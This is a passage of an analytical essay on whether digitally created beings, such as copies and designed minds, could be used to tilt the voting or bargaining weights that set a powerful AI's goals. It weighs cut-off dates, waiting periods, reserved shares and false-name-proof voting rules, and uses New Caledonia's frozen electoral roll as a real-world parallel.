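Making a designed being share its maker's vote is harder to justify than making copies share one. A copy starts with its original's memories and opinions, and may remember accepting the arrangement. A designed being has no such connection with its maker, so it is more like a child made to share a parent's vote. If human families followed the same rule, two parents and their three children would have two votes among the five of them. If children then inherited their parents' votes, an only child would have two, and the only child of two such people would eventually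 have four.

It may also be unclear who the designer is. A company might employ thousands of people to build one mind, and its shareholders might live in several countries. If the company had no vote to share, its creations would presumably have none either, even those it made for reasons unrelated to politics.

B's side could also pay A's supporters to design beings that want B. If one supporter designs 21 of them, her vote is split into 22 parts, and 21 of those go to B. Eleven such deals would have almost the same effect as buying eleven votes, and B would win by 50.5 to 49.5. A state could ban the payments, but it would have trouble proving why someone had designed a particular mind.

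A law that applied only to copies would have to define them. Schwitzgebel describes a range of ways to create an AI person, from duplicating one exactly to blending the parameters of two adults into an infant that grows up slowly in their care. Between these extremes, parents might choose a ready-made adolescent from a library and add some variation. Whatever definition the law used, B's side could create voters that fell just outside it.

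## Could every party's weight be fixed before new beings are created?

Rules about copies fail when somebody makes a being they don't cover. A one-off settlement would avoid this by counting only the founders, the beings that exist when the parties agree on the AI's goal. The parties would write the founders' weights into the goal, and newcomers would affect it only as far as founders care about them. In the 60-40 example, A would keep a weight of 60 and B 40 however many beings B's side makes afterwards, and nobody would have to decide whether those beings are copies.

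### Reading the wishes of people alive now

The best-known plan of this kind comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that an AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act where these predicted wishes agree. It would start with "humanity's billions as they exist today", and a majority of their predicted wishes could then add others, such as chimpanzees. The plan isn't quite a majority vote, because a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused wish of 60%.

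In his later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky explains why he would include all existing humans and nobody else. He leaves out other mammals partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange and could outvote humanity's. If people would care about animals after thinking it over, they can use their own influence to protect them. He leaves out the dead because "people who are still alive" is a simple line that everyone in the present political process can agree on, and the living can bring the dead in later if they think it fair. He includes small children, uncontacted tribes and people frozen in the hope of revival, even though they can't take part in politics now, because ignoring them would be unkind and they will live in the future that the AI shapes.

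This last reason applies equally to created constituents, who will also live in that future. But beings who don't exist yet cannot object to the project or withdraw support from it, and Yudkowsky counts the same inability against including animals and the dead. His reasons therefore don't settle what to do about newcomers. He also thinks leaving a group out is the safer mistake, since the people already included can vote to add it later. However, adding it would reduce their own influence.

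Yudkowsky doesn't discuss in either text making people to gain influence over the result. He also doesn't say whether a copied human mind is an "existing human". If it is, a party can keep adding to the set of people until the AI reads their wishes.

### Setting the weights by agreement

Yudkowsky would give everyone equal weight, but founders could agree on different weights. John Harsanyi proved that if each party and the group as a whole make consistent choices between gambles, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, then the group's goal must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. As Shulman and Bostrom note, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the parties can bargain over them.

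A party's share of the resources depends on its utility function as well as its weight. Suppose A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the AI gives B a share x and A the rest. If each side's utility is proportional to its share, the AI maximises 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x by giving everything to A. If utility is the square root of the share, B gets 4/13, or about 31%, and would need a weight of about 0.45 to get 40%. So the parties would have to agree on how to measure each side's utility as well as on the weights.

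Weights can describe any efficient deal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. He shows that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. The proof relies on the machine being able to choose between policies at random. If one policy gives the parties expected utilities of (10, 0) and another gives (0, 10), a coin toss between them gives (5, 5). The set of achievable pairs therefore has no dents in its outer edge, so every point on that edge maximises some weighted sum.

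### Weights that change after the agreement

In Critch's result, each party's expected utility depends on its own beliefs. If the beliefs differ, an efficient agreement can't keep the weights constant as the machine learns more. Critch and Russell (2017) show this with a cake in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

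A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r and splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of a red cake only if r is at least 2/3. Likewise, Bob gets all of a green cake only if his weight, 1 − r, is at least 2/3, but r and 1 − r can't both be that large. To carry out the bet, the robot has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot later saw. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 in Alice's favour.

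The same rule could overturn the 60-40 split without any new beings. If A's side thought some event 30% likely, B's side thought it 90% likely, and it happened, the ratio of their weights would go from 0.6:0.4 to 0.18:0.36, giving B two-thirds of the weight. A few surprises could leave a party with almost no weight. Two parties that started equal would end up at 729:1 if three independent events happened that one party had thought 10% likely and the other 90% likely. Both would have agreed to this in advance because each expected to gain weight.

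Creating minds could become useful again if the parties had bet on how many there would be. If A's side expected few new digital minds and B's side expected many, B could gain weight by making them. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and no longer wishes to revise its own, and A's side would presumably have become suspicious of B's confident forecast. The agreement could also exclude bets on anything a party can bring about. The parties could instead keep the weights constant, but the deal would then look worse to at least one of them when they sign it.

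### Newcomers who count only through founders

B's side can also gain by creating beings whom the founders care about. Suppose that each of the 100 founders cares about each newcomer's happiness a tenth as much as about her own side winning, and that B's side designs newcomers who can be happy only if B wins. With k newcomers, an AI that adds up the founders' preferences compares 60 for A with 40 + (100 × 0.1 × k) for B. B then needs only three newcomers to win, compared with 21 if newcomers could vote. If the AI instead gives each founder an equal vote, B needs 11 newcomers, because at that number A's supporters care more about the newcomers' happiness than about A winning.

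Founders who expected people to create beings to gain influence over the AI's goals might prefer that the AI never make concessions to those beings, because concessions would encourage people to create more. The new beings would then be miserable through no fault of their own.

Newcomers would be worse off if founders didn't care about them at all. Yudkowsky worried that a selfish majority of extrapolated people might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The rule wouldn't harm the voters, and the victims would have no vote. He thought building protections against this into the AI in advance would be dangerous, since the programmers might get them wrong. He preferred a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted result and could only approve it or stop the AI.

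In the later article, Yudkowsky proposes a different check. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who had contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and use them to accept or reject the result. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again with all existing humans, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. This might protect newcomers from a selfish majority, but they would still depend on the contributors, who would also be founders.

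### Keeping a share for the people already here

A less strict settlement would reserve part of the future for existing people and let newcomers compete for the rest. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several minimum levels, in decreasing order of plausibility. Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. Existing humanity should control a significant fraction of accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, spread broadly.

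Under the last of these, the size of a human's share relative to a newcomer's depends on how many newcomers there are. If there are a thousand newcomers for every human and humans get a tenth of the resources, each human has about 111 times a newcomer's share. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a much smaller reservation, in which humans get 0.01% and digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into wellbeing get 99.99%. The table gives a human's share as a multiple of a newcomer's.

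| Newcomers per human | Humans keep 10% | Humans keep 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 100 |

If the digital population grows enough, even the smaller share makes humans a privileged class. Humans' greater needs might justify some of the difference.

A reserved share protects humans as a group better than it protects one group of humans from another. Suppose 100 founders are split 60-40 between sides A and B, and B creates newcomers who all support it. If everyone has equal weight over the AI's goal, B needs 21 newcomers for a majority. If the founders keep 10% of the weight, split 60-40, and everyone, old and new, shares the rest equally, B needs 23. If the founders keep half, B needs 51. B can never get a majority if the founders keep at least five-sixths, but that is close to fixing all the weights.

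### Mistakes that would last

Fixed weights would also permanently preserve the effects of past injustices that Baum describes, such as how genocide reduced Indigenous peoples' share of humanity. If founders bargained over the weights, the more powerful ones would probably get more weight. The losers could not try again later, as they can in a democracy.

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that might remove the will to reverse them. Yudkowsky shares this worry. In his plan, extrapolated humanity can rewrite the process or shut it down, and he expects direct voting to replace it once people are wise enough. This would allow the AI's goals to improve, but the parties would then have to decide whether newcomers could vote, a question the settlement was meant to avoid. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to Yudkowsky's proposal, favours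 an ongoing interaction between the AI and humanity over working out a "final" collective volition beforehand, which would raise the question even sooner.

In 1719, Britain considered a bill that would have nearly fixed the size of the House of Lords. Around New Year 1712, Queen Anne had created twelve peers, which gave her ministers a majority there for peace with France. The Peerage Bill would have prevented this from happening again by allowing the Crown six more peerages, and after that a new one only when an old one died out. The families already sitting would have kept their power. The House of Commons rejected the bill by 269 votes to 177, partly because many members hoped for peerages themselves. Digital minds that don't exist yet would have nobody in a similar position to vote for them. Keeping the power to create peers also proved useful in 1832, when the threat of using it helped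 to get the Reform Act through the Lords.

### What happens to the weights of the dead

If a founder's weight disappears when she dies, the survivors gain influence. B would win the 60-40 vote by 40 to 39 after the deaths of 21 of A's supporters, the same number of beings that B would otherwise have to create. Digital founders would have a large advantage if they didn't age, and everyone would have a reason to outlive the other side or to kill its members.

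Founders could leave their weights to heirs instead. The total would stay the same, as it does when a copy clan shares one vote, and some newcomers would get a say. But a founder could leave all her weight to a being designed to agree with her. If B's supporters did this, B's 40 would never fall, while A might lose some of its 60 if its supporters left their weights to ordinary children. Inheritance would also make a newcomer's say depend on whether a founder had liked her.

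The AI could also read everyone's wishes once and keep following them after those people died. Killing a founder would then achieve nothing, but later generations would live forever under the wishes of a dead one. It would also matter a great deal whether someone died the day before the reading or the day after. Bostrom and Shulman think that even past generations have some claim, and find it very plausible that the dead should get more than 1% of humanity's allocation. If humanity had 10% of everything, that would be more than 0.1% of the total. Somebody would have to decide what the dead had wanted, and might have to choose among many versions of their wishes.

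### The rush before the date

Once people know when the AI will count the founders, each side has a reason to create as many supporters as it can before then. The incentive is stronger than before an ordinary election, because a side with a majority on that day would keep it.

Suppose 60 founders support A and 40 support B, and each side's weight is its share of all supporters, including any it creates. Each side values complete control at 10,000 times the cost of making one being, and partial control in proportion. Each keeps creating supporters until the next one would cost more than it adds. If both can do this, each ends up with 2,500 supporters, of whom A has created 2,440 and B 2,460. In units of the cost of one being, A's original 60% was worth 6,000 and B's 40% was worth 4,000. Each side now has half the control, worth 5,000, but subtracting the cost of the new beings leaves A with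 2,560 and B with 2,540. Both are worse off than when they started, and they have created 4,900 new persons just to increase their own shares.

A single new being might do much more damage. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a danger in a version of the moral parliament where, if the delegates fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to be dictator. Suppose any of the 100 founders, as dictator, would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, but somebody adds one being who would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Without a deal, each founder faces a 100/101 chance of 1 and a 1/101 chance of −100, which averages 0. The founders would therefore be no worse off giving the new being everything it wanted in return for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. With that starting point, excluding beings created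 after a cutoff date would not help if one such being had been admitted before it.

### Choosing a date in the past

The parties could stop the rush by fixing weights as of a date that had already passed when they announced it, because beings created after the announcement would add no weight. This works only if people didn't expect it. A party that thought a settlement was likely could start creating beings now, in case the parties later chose a date after those beings were created. The safest date would be one before the first digital mind existed.

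That date would exclude every digital mind, including those made for non-political reasons, and every human child born since. A date 15 years in the past would exclude everyone under 15, although Yudkowsky specifically wants to include small children. The parties could make an exception for human births, but they would then be treating beings differently because of how they came into existence, even though neither a child nor a digital mind chose when it was created.

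A past date also lets everyone see who would win. If A led by 60 to 40 in January and B by 61 to 60 in June, A's side would argue for January and B's side for June. Baum points out that when several designs of a social choice system are ethically defensible, the designers can pick the one that gives the result they want. A future date hides the result but gives each side a reason to create more beings before it arrives. Drawing a date by lot from the past few years would avoid some of these problems, though the parties would still have to agree on the range, and each could work out its chances.

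Back-dating would also need reliable records. The B side could present a new mind as an old one that had been dormant, or claim that a copy made yesterday was the same person as an original who qualified. If the AI used founders' present wishes, a party could alter founders' minds instead of creating new ones. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people may be able to reprogram a digital mind's goals directly, with or without its consent. To remove the incentive, the AI would have to use a record of each mind as it was on the chosen date, and few biological humans would have one. Back-dating is therefore a poor way to decide who deserves a say, although it works well against a late rush to create minds.

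### Whether a later majority would keep the deal

Before any newcomers exist, a reserved share looks attractive from almost every side. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to highly efficient digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the digital economy would be so rich. Both should prefer the split to an even chance of either extreme, which would give each side only about half of what it wanted.

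Shulman and Bostrom separate this question from whether it would be permissible to carry out the deal afterwards. Once the digital minds exist, a simple utilitarian would want to give them the last 0.01% too, and the minds might say that they never agreed to the deal. Humans are also born under constitutions they didn't write, but they can usually change them. Humans could reply that the newcomers owe their existence to the deal, since the founders might not have allowed so many digital minds without it. That gives the newcomers reason to be glad of the deal, but it doesn't show that they have a duty to keep it forever.

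Even a deal that most newcomers accepted might not last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate, but at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If a society running a thousand times as fast as ours seized its human minority's property once per century of its own time, humans would go through this about every five weeks.

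Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of protective minds. This would help, but these guardians would be created constituents too, and many would be needed. If 100,000 newcomers wanted to end the reserved share of 100 founders, the founders would need 199,900 guardians on their side to make up two-thirds of the votes. The guardians could then outvote everyone else on any other question, including the choice between A and B, so both sides would want to design them. Shulman and Bostrom think designers might add the wish to protect humans with a "light touch" that left a mind free to go about its other business. The guardians would then form their own views about A and B, and the founders would keep their property but lose control of the decision.

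Bostrom and Shulman also propose a milder policy for later generations, which is to favor creating minds whose combined preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. This would need fewer guardians, but someone, most obviously the founders, would have to judge every proposed mind by its opinions.

Instead of relying on votes, the founders could use "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together so that both understood how it worked, but this fails if one side hides flaws too subtle for the other to detect. If the less skilled side is capable of building a bot itself, it could do so and let the more skilled side inspect it. A treaty bot could enforce even an unfair agreement against a later majority for a very long time. Bostrom and Shulman include tyrannical rule among the things that copies of a committed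 mind could enforce.

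## Could the right to vote depend on when or how a being was created?

An AI might keep taking instructions from an electorate that votes every few years, instead of following bargaining weights that its founders set once. Somebody would then have to decide before each election which newcomers could vote. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates of himself in time to register for the November elections. Among 100 million voters, the duplicates could overturn any lead of less than one percentage point. Schwitzgebel also describes a being that can split into a thousand and merge again. It could likewise time its splitting to the election.

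Lawmakers could respond with a cut-off date, so that only beings that existed by a certain day ever get a vote. They could impose a waiting period, so that every newcomer gets a vote after some years. Or they could reduce the voting power only of beings that were made illegally. These rules depend on a date or on whether the maker broke the law, so nobody has to judge how alike two minds are, which is hard to measure and easy to fake.

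### What a waiting period can stop

A waiting period works well against splitting and merging to gain votes. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* suggested giving copies the vote after a moderate period, by which time they would have diverged from the original. Another commenter pointed out that a wait would at least stop people from multiplying right before an election and merging right after. With a seven-year wait, the being that split into a thousand would have to stay split for seven years to gain 999 votes. By then, some of the thousand might not want to merge or vote alike.

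If new minds had to wait seven years to vote, the law would have to say which minds are new. When a mind splits evenly in two, both halves remember the same past, and neither has a better claim to be the original. If the law treats both as new, the original mind's vote is lost for seven years, and an enemy could cause this by copying that mind without permission. If it treats both as old, the waiting period doesn't stop anyone from gaining votes by splitting. Probably one half would have to keep the old creation date, by agreement or by lot, and the other would have to wait to vote, even if it remembers voting for decades.

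It is harder to say how long the wait should be. Schwitzgebel thinks eighteen years seems excessive for AI systems that are already mature adults. He considers seven years, which he describes as a typical wait for immigrants who want to apply for citizenship, but thinks this could still produce political chaos after a few election cycles. To see why, suppose in the 60-40 example that every B supporter, old or new, makes one copy a year, that copies can vote after seven years, and that A's side makes no copies.

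| End of year | B supporters in existence | B supporters with a vote | A supporters with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 7 | 5,120 | 40 | 60 |
| 8 | 10,240 | 80 | 60 |
| 9 | 20,480 | 160 | 60 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 320 | 60 |

A keeps its majority for seven years and then loses it permanently. With an eighteen-year wait, B would win by the same 80 to 60 in year 19, but by then B would have about 21 million supporters, and only 80 of them could vote. A longer wait therefore protects A for longer but leaves far more people without a vote. A maker willing to wait doesn't need the doubling, since 21 copies created in the first week would be enough to win the election seven years later.

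Newcomers can also shift power before they can vote. In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, Robo-Elon creates a million duplicates the day before a census. If the law divides seats among districts by population, his district gains seats, and its existing voters choose who fills them. The United States Constitution once gave slaveholding states extra seats in a similar way, by counting each enslaved person, who could not vote, as three-fifths of a person. Dividing seats by the number of eligible voters would prevent this, but districts full of newcomers still waiting for the vote would then have very few representatives.

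### Why a copy's wait is unlike a child's

Ordinary voting ages also leave people without a vote for years, but few adults complain, because everyone who lives long enough outgrows them. The philosopher Axel Gosseries discusses this reasoning in a paper for Bowman's volume. Under what he calls lifetime equality, we should compare what people get over their whole lives, not only at one moment. If everybody waits 18 years and then votes until death, a teenager gets no less than her grandmother did. Gosseries adds that such rules are less neutral than they look, because someone who dies young loses more than someone who lives to 90.

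That exception could become the normal case for digital minds. A firm might run a copy for a month to finish a job and then shut it down, so the copy would never vote. In the doubling example, 127 of every 128 B supporters are still waiting to vote at any time from year seven onwards. Each will get a vote if she survives, but most of the people living under the AI's decisions will have had no say in them.

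People also defend voting ages by arguing that children don't yet understand politics well enough. A copy of an adult understands as much as the original did, and may remember having already waited 18 years. Many states also make new residents wait to vote. Gosseries takes this to reflect a concern that they should first get to know local life. That concern might justify a wait for a designed being with no experience of the society it has joined, but a copy already has the original's experience.

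Gosseries gives two further reasons for tying votes to residence. People who will live with a decision are more likely to care about getting it right, and they need protection from other people's decisions. He concludes that how long someone will stay matters more than how long she has been there. By this reasoning, a new mind with centuries ahead of it has a strong claim to vote at once, while the thousand voters who will merge the next day have a weak one. The law could give votes only to copies that intend to stay separate, but officials would not find out until after the election whether the copies had meant it.

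The best argument for making a copy wait to vote is that it gives everyone else time to adjust. A's supporters could try to persuade the newcomers or negotiate with B's side before losing their majority. This benefit is real, but waiting denies the vote to persons who have done nothing wrong, so the argument supports a wait of a few years much better than a wait of eighteen.

### New Caledonia's electoral roll

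New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has used both a waiting period and a cut-off date. The Nouméa Accord of May 1998 set up transitional arrangements for the territory's move to self-determination. During the negotiations, representatives of the local population worried that recent arrivals voting in large numbers could decide elections. A law of March 1999 therefore required people to have lived there for ten years to vote for the provincial assemblies and Congress, which passes local laws. Young people could also qualify through an eligible parent.

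In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of Bruno Py, a law lecturer who took a university post in New Caledonia in 1995 that required him to live there. Officials refused to let him register for the 1999 elections because he had not lived in the territory for ten years. The judges accepted that the rule had a legitimate aim, but said that ten years "might appear disproportionate". Py had to obey local laws, including criminal laws with penalties of up to ten years in prison, and the wait was as long as two terms of Congress. The judges nevertheless upheld the rule unanimously because of local conditions. It had helped to calm a bloody conflict, and they regarded the whole system as "incomplete and provisional", a stage on the way to full sovereignty.

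A campaigner told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the ruling allowed for the possibility of freezing the electorate, which France later did. RNZ's *New Caledonia group takes France to court over voter registration system* (2019) describes a provincial roll restricted to citizens who had arrived and registered before 1998. Someone who arrived in 2000 could have voted from 2010 under the ten-year wait, but under the freeze she could never vote in provincial elections, however long she stayed. The roll also came to exclude people born in the territory if their parents had arrived too late, because they had no eligible parent to qualify through.

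In May 2024, a plan to widen New Caledonia's electoral roll set off riots that left 14 people dead and caused more than €2 billion in damage, according to *Pro-France loyalists lead in New Caledonia's Southern Province election as turnout falls* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026). In September 2025, France's Constitutional Council upheld the freeze on the roll (RNZ, 2025), but it also said a future review could take account of population changes and ease the growing conflict with universal suffrage.

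On 2 April 2026, the National Assembly voted 190 to 107 to reject, without debate, an attempt to replace the Nouméa Accord (Devpolicy Blog, *After Bougival*, 2026). Parliament then passed a narrower law that added people born in New Caledonia to the electoral roll. The Constitutional Council approved it on 28 May. The law added 10,575 voters, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). About 1,700 spouses and civil partners of voters remained excluded, according to Decloitre's *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia's electoral roll* (2026). Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of the National Assembly, objected that France could not change the roll without the agreement of the colonised people, the indigenous Kanak.

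Neither side won control of Congress in the election of 28 June. The main pro-France alliance won 24 of the 54 seats and the pro-independence parties won 26 (Decloitre, *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia's provincial elections*, 2026). In November, France's overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said she would respect the local parties' wish not to resume talks on the territory's future before the end of the French president's term (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *Avenir institutionnel*, 2026). She proposed changes to the law that governs the territory in the meantime. Twenty-eight years after the accord, a system that judges had accepted as provisional was still largely in place.

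A digital electorate could face the same problem much sooner. In New Caledonia, it took a generation for thousands of people born there to grow up without a vote, but thousands of digital minds without a vote could be created in a week.

The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make excluding digital minds harder to justify. New Caledonia's rule was meant to protect the self-determination of a colonised territory. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, whose view the European Court of Human Rights cited, accepted limits on who could vote in the territory's referendums, but only for votes within a self-determination process. An existing majority that only wanted to keep its lead could not use this defence. Py could also vote in French national elections, and he later moved back to mainland France. A created constituent might have no other vote and be unable to move anywhere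 unaffected by the AI's decisions.

However, the people New Caledonia excluded were migrants and their children, not beings that one side had created for their votes. A's supporters would have a stronger complaint against B's side than anyone could have against a lecturer who moved for a job.

A place on New Caledonia's roll also passes from parents to children, which would not work for minds that can copy themselves. If copies counted as descendants and could vote, B's side could add as many voters as it liked. If no descendants could vote, the cut-off would prevent this but exclude almost everyone. In the doubling example, there would be 41,020 people after ten years, and only the original 100 could vote. A would keep winning by 60 to 40, although only 60 of the 41,020 wanted it. If lawmakers let human children vote but not copies, the right to vote would become a hereditary status that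 digital newcomers could never gain.

### Less power for copies that somebody made illegally

A law could restrict only the newcomers whose makers broke the rules, rather than excluding all newcomers. For example, Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Such limits seem to conflict with the principle that a being's origin does not affect its moral status, but they reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment.

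The reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that this difference in treatment is fair. Bostrom and Shulman write that their non-discrimination principles are meant above all to stop digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste. A large population that had no vote because of how it was created would look a good deal like one. Two digital minds might be alike in every other way, but only one could vote because the other's maker didn't have a licence.

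The obvious objection to denying a copy the vote is that it punishes her for her maker's crime. Many countries once limited what children born outside marriage could inherit, partly to discourage their parents, and most people now think this punished the wrong person. A defender of denying copies the vote could answer that it isn't a punishment. If a thief gives his daughter a stolen painting, she has to give it back, although she is innocent. Taking away the copies' votes would similarly restore the influence A's supporters had before. But this assumes that the copy's vote belongs to somebody else, which is false if every person who must live under the AI's decisions is entitled to a vote.

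Punishing the maker would be fairer, but it might not work, since Robo-Elon might gladly go to prison if his million duplicates kept their votes. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of personal punishment does not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, so sanctions might have to target the group's goals or the creators of such minds. Limiting the copies' votes would target the group's goals by stopping the crime from achieving its purpose, which seems to be the strongest argument for the rule.

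Limiting the votes of unlawful copies only works if the limit is severe, because B's side could make up for fractional votes by creating more copies. If each copy had half a vote, B's side would need 41 copies instead of 21. To reliably protect A's lead, the law would have to give unlawful copies no vote, or a fixed total to share among them.

A commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed that anyone who made an illegal clone should lose all their legal rights, including their property, to the clone. In the 60-40 example, B would still have 40 votes, and the new copy would be a full citizen. Another commenter replied that the threat might not deter someone about to be copied, because they have no reason to care more about the original than about the copy. If somebody made 100 clones before the police arrived, each might get a hundredth of a vote and a hundredth of the property, which could be too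 little to live on.

The rule also depends on who decides what is unlawful. While A had its 60 to 40 majority, it could ban copying by B's supporters and license copying by its own. If B's side later won power, it could pardon its copies and restore their votes. A licensing system would need to treat both sides alike and be hard for either to change. Even then, it would deny some persons a vote because they were created unlawfully, which they could not have prevented.

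### Dormant, rewritten and restored minds

Rules based on dates don't distinguish between how long a mind has existed and how long it has lived. B's side could make a million minds today, switch them off, and wake them seven years later with full voting rights and exactly the opinions they started with. Storing them would cost far less than running them, and A's supporters would have had no chance to talk to them. A cut-off date has the same weakness, because minds stored before it could wake up decades later as members of a privileged class.

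Counting only the time a mind spends running would not be enough, because a mind that ran at a hundredth of normal speed would experience only about 26 days in seven years. If the law counted experienced time instead, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would complete its seven years in about two and a half days. The law could require seven years by both measures, but then a mind that could only afford to run at a tenth of normal speed would wait 70 years.

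B's side could also win by reprogramming 11 of A's supporters who already had the vote, without changing anyone's date of creation. Bostrom and Shulman add that one mind's hardware or robotic body could be cheap to repurpose for a copy of another, so an impostor could take over an old voter's identity. Stricter rules for new minds would make an old mind's vote more valuable to anyone who could hijack it.

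Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one safeguard, letting an earlier saved state of a mind see the effects of later changes and then approve or veto them. This could protect someone whom B's side had altered against her will, as long as the saved state was safe from tampering. It would not help if the earlier self was part of the plan. Many elections will be about questions that nobody foresaw when the minds were made, but a party could keep a stock of old, obliging minds and have them agree to new opinions before each election.

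Lawmakers could restart the waiting period after any large change to a mind's goals. But Bostrom and Shulman list breaking an addiction as a benefit of altering minds, and a person should not have to give up her vote for seven years to do that. Humans can change their politics completely within a few years and keep their votes. The law would need to distinguish a changed mind from a replaced one. It could perhaps go by how suddenly the change happened, but someone could evade that test by making the change gradually.

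Backups make the date of creation uncertain. Suppose a digital woman dies when her computer burns, and her family restores her from a copy saved last year. Her creation date could be her first day of life, the day of the backup, or the day she was restored. Bostrom and Shulman think that resuming a digital mind can be like waking from a coma, which suggests she should keep her original date. If she lost that date, B's side could disenfranchise digital opponents by destroying their computers, because the restored minds would have to start waiting again.

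But if restored minds keep their original dates, B's side can restore minds that have not died. Schwitzgebel describes someone who buys a new robot body before the old one fails and installs her backup immediately, so that two of her exist at once. Both have the same memories and original date. The law could let only one of them use that date, but officials would have to know about every running copy, including any that B's side had hidden abroad.

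Bostrom and Shulman think that society will need to monitor any hardware capable of housing digital minds, even if it is privately owned. To protect privacy, a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime and then discard its memories of the search. Such inspectors might find the second copy, but if both copies had been running since the same day, the inspectors could not learn from any search which one should keep the vote.

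## Could creating constituents be made not to pay?

Rules about who may vote leave people with a motive to create minds, so officials have to work out who made each mind, when and why. They could avoid much of this work if creating minds gave the makers no advantage. Either of Bostrom and Shulman's two remedies for mass-produced minds could achieve this. A change to the voting system could stop extra supporters from counting, and regulation could make them too expensive or too difficult to create.

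### Voting rules that ignore extra votes

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Researchers study such rules mainly for websites where one person can open many accounts, but the rules would also stop a B supporter from gaining by making copies that vote as she does. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, since a second vote can change the result.

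Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, combine false-name-proofness with participation, which means that nobody does better by not voting. Suppose a woman votes, and then a copy with the same preferences votes too. Because the rule is false-name-proof, the copy's vote can't lead to an outcome the woman likes better, and because of participation, it can't lead to one the copy likes less. Since their preferences are the same, the outcome can't change if they are never indifferent between two outcomes. Duplicates can then be removed one at a time without changing the result, so 60 votes for A and 40 for B must give the same result as one vote for each.

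The outcome can therefore depend on whether anyone holds a view, but not on how many people do. If the rule also treats A and B alike, it provides no basis for choosing between them when each gets one vote. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can meet all these conditions without using chance.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) works out which rules are possible if they can use chance. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers. If the voters don't all prefer the same one, it flips a fair coin to choose between them.

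In the 60-40 example, B then has a 50% chance of winning whether it has 40 supporters or 40 million. B's side has no reason to make copies, but only because the rule already gives it a better chance than its share of supporters would. B would also have a 50% chance with a single supporter among a million people.

The protection also covers only people who already have a vote. If all 100 founders wanted A, a foreign company with no vote could create one being that wanted B and give B up to a 50% chance of being chosen. The effect could be worse with three options. Suppose the 100 founders disagree about A and B but all rank C last. Under the most responsive of Conitzer's rules, A and B each have a 50% chance and C has none. Adding one being that ranks C first gives each option a one-third chance, even if C is a catastrophe for everyone else.

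A voting rule could treat some options differently from others. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a result by Fioravanti and Massó about choosing items from a list, in which the rules that meet the conditions adopt an item either if at least one voter wants it or only if all do. One created being could then force an item through under the first kind of rule or block it under the second. These rules also depend on voters judging each item separately, and people would surely care about combinations of an AI's goals. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee that would love to employ either of two professors but expects chaos if it hires both.

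A rule that ignores duplicates deprives no one of a say if the duplicates are fake accounts. If they are persons, the rule ignores persons, although it treats the founders just as badly, since 60 founders count for no more than one.

### When each extra vote has a cost

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that winning is worth 1 to each supporter and that each extra vote costs c. As long as both sides have at least one vote, their best rule gives the leading side a chance of

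½ + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. One more vote raises a side's chance by at most c, so it never gains a voter more than it costs. In the 60-40 example, A is certain to win if an extra vote costs at least 0.025, or a fortieth of what winning is worth to one supporter. Wagman and Conitzer prove that in very large electorates this rule almost always picks the majority's choice, because near-ties become rare.

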